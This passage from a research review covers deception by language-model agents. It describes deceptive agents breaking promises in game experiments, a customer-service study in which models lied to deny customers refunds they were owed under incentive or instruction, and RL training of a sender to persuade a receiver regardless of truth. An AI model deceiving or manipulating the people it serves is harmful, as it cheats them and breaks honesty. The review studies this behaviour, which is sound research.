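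The figure of 0.02 bits exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the deceptive agents played much like an always-defect strategy. An agent that defects in 90% of rounds leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its next move, so even perfectly truthful messages couldn't carry 0.50 bits about that move. A normalised measure would allow a fairer comparison. The broken promises are clearer evidence of deception.

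The success of deception depended on how partners could respond. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where partners can retaliate, communication drove the deceptive persona out of a simulated population in which more successful personas spread. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a four-player game in which agents shared a resource and couldn't exclude anyone who failed to maintain it. With one deceptive agent and three benevolent ones, messages raised the deceptive agent's payoff from 3.8 to 7.1 points per round and lowered each benevolent agent's from 2.1 to 1.4.

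### An incentive to lie and an order to lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates a stated incentive from an explicit instruction more directly. Eighteen models acted as customer-service agents in cases where the customer was entitled to something, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew what the customer should get, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying. One prompt gave the agent a business reason to deny the claim, and another told it to deny the claim and make up an explanation.

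With only the incentive, the models lied in about 25% of cases on average. With the instruction, they lied in about 69%. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Lied with incentive only | Lied when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

The rates are for customers who began with little trust in the agent. An incentive alone was enough to make some models lie often, which a test of a single model could easily miss. The instruction to lie also came with a deceptive role and worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction itself.

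Another language model played the customers, who differed in how readily they believed the agent. A payoff-maximising sender has more to gain from lying to a trusting customer. The models lied at about the same rate at every level of trust, but among the 11 that lied most, the success rate of incentive-driven lies rose from 18% with wary customers to 58% with trusting ones.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that agents in a game about sustaining a shared resource made false declarations about their plans without being prompted to, and made more of them when deception was explicitly allowed.

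### Training language models on the conflict itself

To connect these results with the earlier learning experiments, researchers would have to reward language models for what their messages achieve. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) did this for the sender, using reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to persuade another model to support a claim. The sender's reward depended only on how far the receiver moved along a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

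The average shift over three rounds of conversation rose from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 afterwards. The trained sender also became more persuasive to two kinds of receiver it had not trained with, so it had not simply found a weakness in one model. But the receiver's weights stayed fixed, so it couldn't learn to discount the sender's claims. Cheng and You also used a single reward that favoured more support whatever the truth, so their experiment can't show how information changes with the degree of conflict. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) raises a related concern that models trained to win over audiences may adopt strategies that work at the expense of the truth.

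The customer-service study came closer to varying the reward. Fine-tuning models towards honesty made them lie less under the business incentive, but training them to favour the company did not measurably increase their lying. These tests covered only a few models and modest amounts of training, so stronger training could still have an effect.

No published experiment appears to train both a language-model sender and a language-model receiver while varying the bias between their rewards. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) examines a learning sender and receiver at several levels of misalignment, but its sender chooses only how often to give the receiver the best advice and doesn't write messages.

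A language-model sender and receiver with conflicting goals might not behave like the tabular learners, even with the same payoffs as those learners. The sender could start by adding the bias to its reports, and the receiver could learn to subtract it. The sender would then gain by adding twice the bias, and the receiver by subtracting twice as much. A tabular sender has a fixed list of messages, but a language model can keep writing larger numbers, including numbers above 1. The exaggeration could therefore grow without limit while the messages stayed informative, unless training made the sender's reports too erratic for the receiver to follow.
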